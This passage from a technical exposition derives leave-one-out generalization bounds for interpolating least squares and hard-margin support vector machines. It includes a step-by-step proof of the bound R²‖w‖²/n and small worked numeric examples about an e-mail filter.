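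The new data are therefore easy to predict if fitting them along with the training data requires only slightly longer weights. In the two-point example, let (1, 0) be the training point and (0.5, 1) the new one. Then w = (1, 0), v = (1, 0.5) and D² = 1, so the bound is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. The actual loss is also (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Liang and Recht had shown that the bound always equals the loss when there is only one new point.

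The theorem requires that some weight vector fits both data sets exactly. It does not apply if, for example, two identical e-mails have different labels.

Suppose the points are independent draws, every input has norm at most R, and one vector of norm B fits every point in the population exactly. The expected squared risk after training on m points is at most R² times the expected growth of ‖w‖² when one more point is added. Summing these bounds over m = 1 to n cancels the intermediate norms, so the average of the n expected risks is at most R²B²/n. At least one sample size up to n must do as well as the average, but the result does not identify which. To get a bound at n itself, Liang and Recht suggest either assuming that the expected risk or the error never rises with more data, or averaging the weight vectors from all the sample sizes.

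### The support vector machine bound

For the hard-margin SVM, Raginsky and Recht bound the leave-one-out loss directly. Let w be the shortest vector with margin at least 1 on all n training points, and w₋ᵢ the shortest such vector for the points other than i. If every input has norm at most R, then

average left-out hinge loss ≤ R²‖w‖²/n.

The proof uses a standard fact about this problem. The solution has the form w = Σ αⱼyⱼxⱼ with non-negative coefficients whose sum is ‖w‖². Any other non-negative coefficients a give a lower bound:

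Σ aⱼ − ½‖Σ aⱼyⱼxⱼ‖² ≤ ½‖w‖².

Let ℓ be the hinge loss of w₋ᵢ at point i.

1. Take the coefficients for w₋ᵢ and give point i the coefficient ℓ/‖x_i‖². Substituting these into the lower bound shows that ½‖w‖² exceeds ½‖w₋ᵢ‖² by at least ℓ²/(2‖x_i‖²).
2. Take the coefficients for w and drop α_i. The same kind of lower bound for the smaller problem shows that ½‖w‖² exceeds ½‖w₋ᵢ‖² by at most ½α_i²‖x_i‖².
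3. Together these give ℓ ≤ ‖x_i‖²α_i ≤ R²α_i. Summing over all points gives R²‖w‖², because the coefficients sum to ‖w‖².

Hinge loss is at least 1 at every mistake, so the SVM gets at most R²‖w‖² left-out points wrong, however many points there are. If the points are independent draws and some vector of norm B has margin at least 1 everywhere, the identity gives an expected population error of at most R²B²/n after training on n − 1 points. (Raginsky and Recht print the condition as a margin of at least 0, but zero weights would satisfy that with B = 0.)

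With R = 1, B = 5 and n = 100,000, the expected error is at most 0.025%, so by Markov's inequality at least 95% of samples give an error below 0.5%. Grønlund and colleagues showed that a margin bound for all linear rules at once must contain a logarithm. This bound can omit it because it covers only the SVM. The firm could use the bound only if its messages were separable with that margin.

As Raginsky and Recht note, Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved the result in a 1974 book. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* gives a related version with an unpenalised constant term. It also gives a second limit, the number of support vectors divided by the number of points, which holds because removing a point that is not a support vector leaves the solution unchanged. Worrell applies this limit to SVMs that tolerate training errors, but cautions that it does not link the number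 of support vectors to the error of any particular classifier.

In the four-point example, the SVM makes no training mistakes and has two support vectors, at x = 0 and x = 1. If a score of zero counts as a mistake, the SVM misclassifies each of them when that point is left out. The leave-one-out error is therefore 50% for the SVM, which equals the second limit, and 25% for least squares.

### What the deterministic bounds give for the 0-1 error

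Both theorems bound the 0-1 error by a larger loss, so neither can show that a classifier has low error when its scores have the right sign but are very small. In the earlier example with survival 0.01 and contamination 0.001, the average hinge loss is about 0.99, which is as uninformative as the squared risk of 0.98, although the 0-1 error is only about 3.2%.

When the scores on new points are not small, the SVM bound is more useful for classification than the interpolation theorem. It requires only margins of at least 1, rather than an exact fit to labels of ±1, and it applies at the actual sample size rather than at an unknown better one.

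Raginsky and Recht also treat algorithms that do not fit the training data perfectly. For least squares, they bound how much the trained weights' squared loss on new data can exceed the lowest squared loss of any linear function on that data. The bound is proportional to the squared length of the difference between the gradients of the average losses on the training and new data, taken at the best weights for the new data. For independent draws, this is typically of order 1/n. But the linear function with the lowest squared loss can still misclassify points. If the four points of the earlier example serve as both data sets, the gradients are identical and the bound is zero, but least squares misclassifies one of the four points.

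Raginsky and Recht say that they cannot easily recast proofs of PAC-Bayes bounds in this way, or proofs of uniform convergence bounds that exploit the symmetry of explicitly random quantities such as Rademacher complexity. The ramp-loss bound for the e-mail filter is of the second kind.
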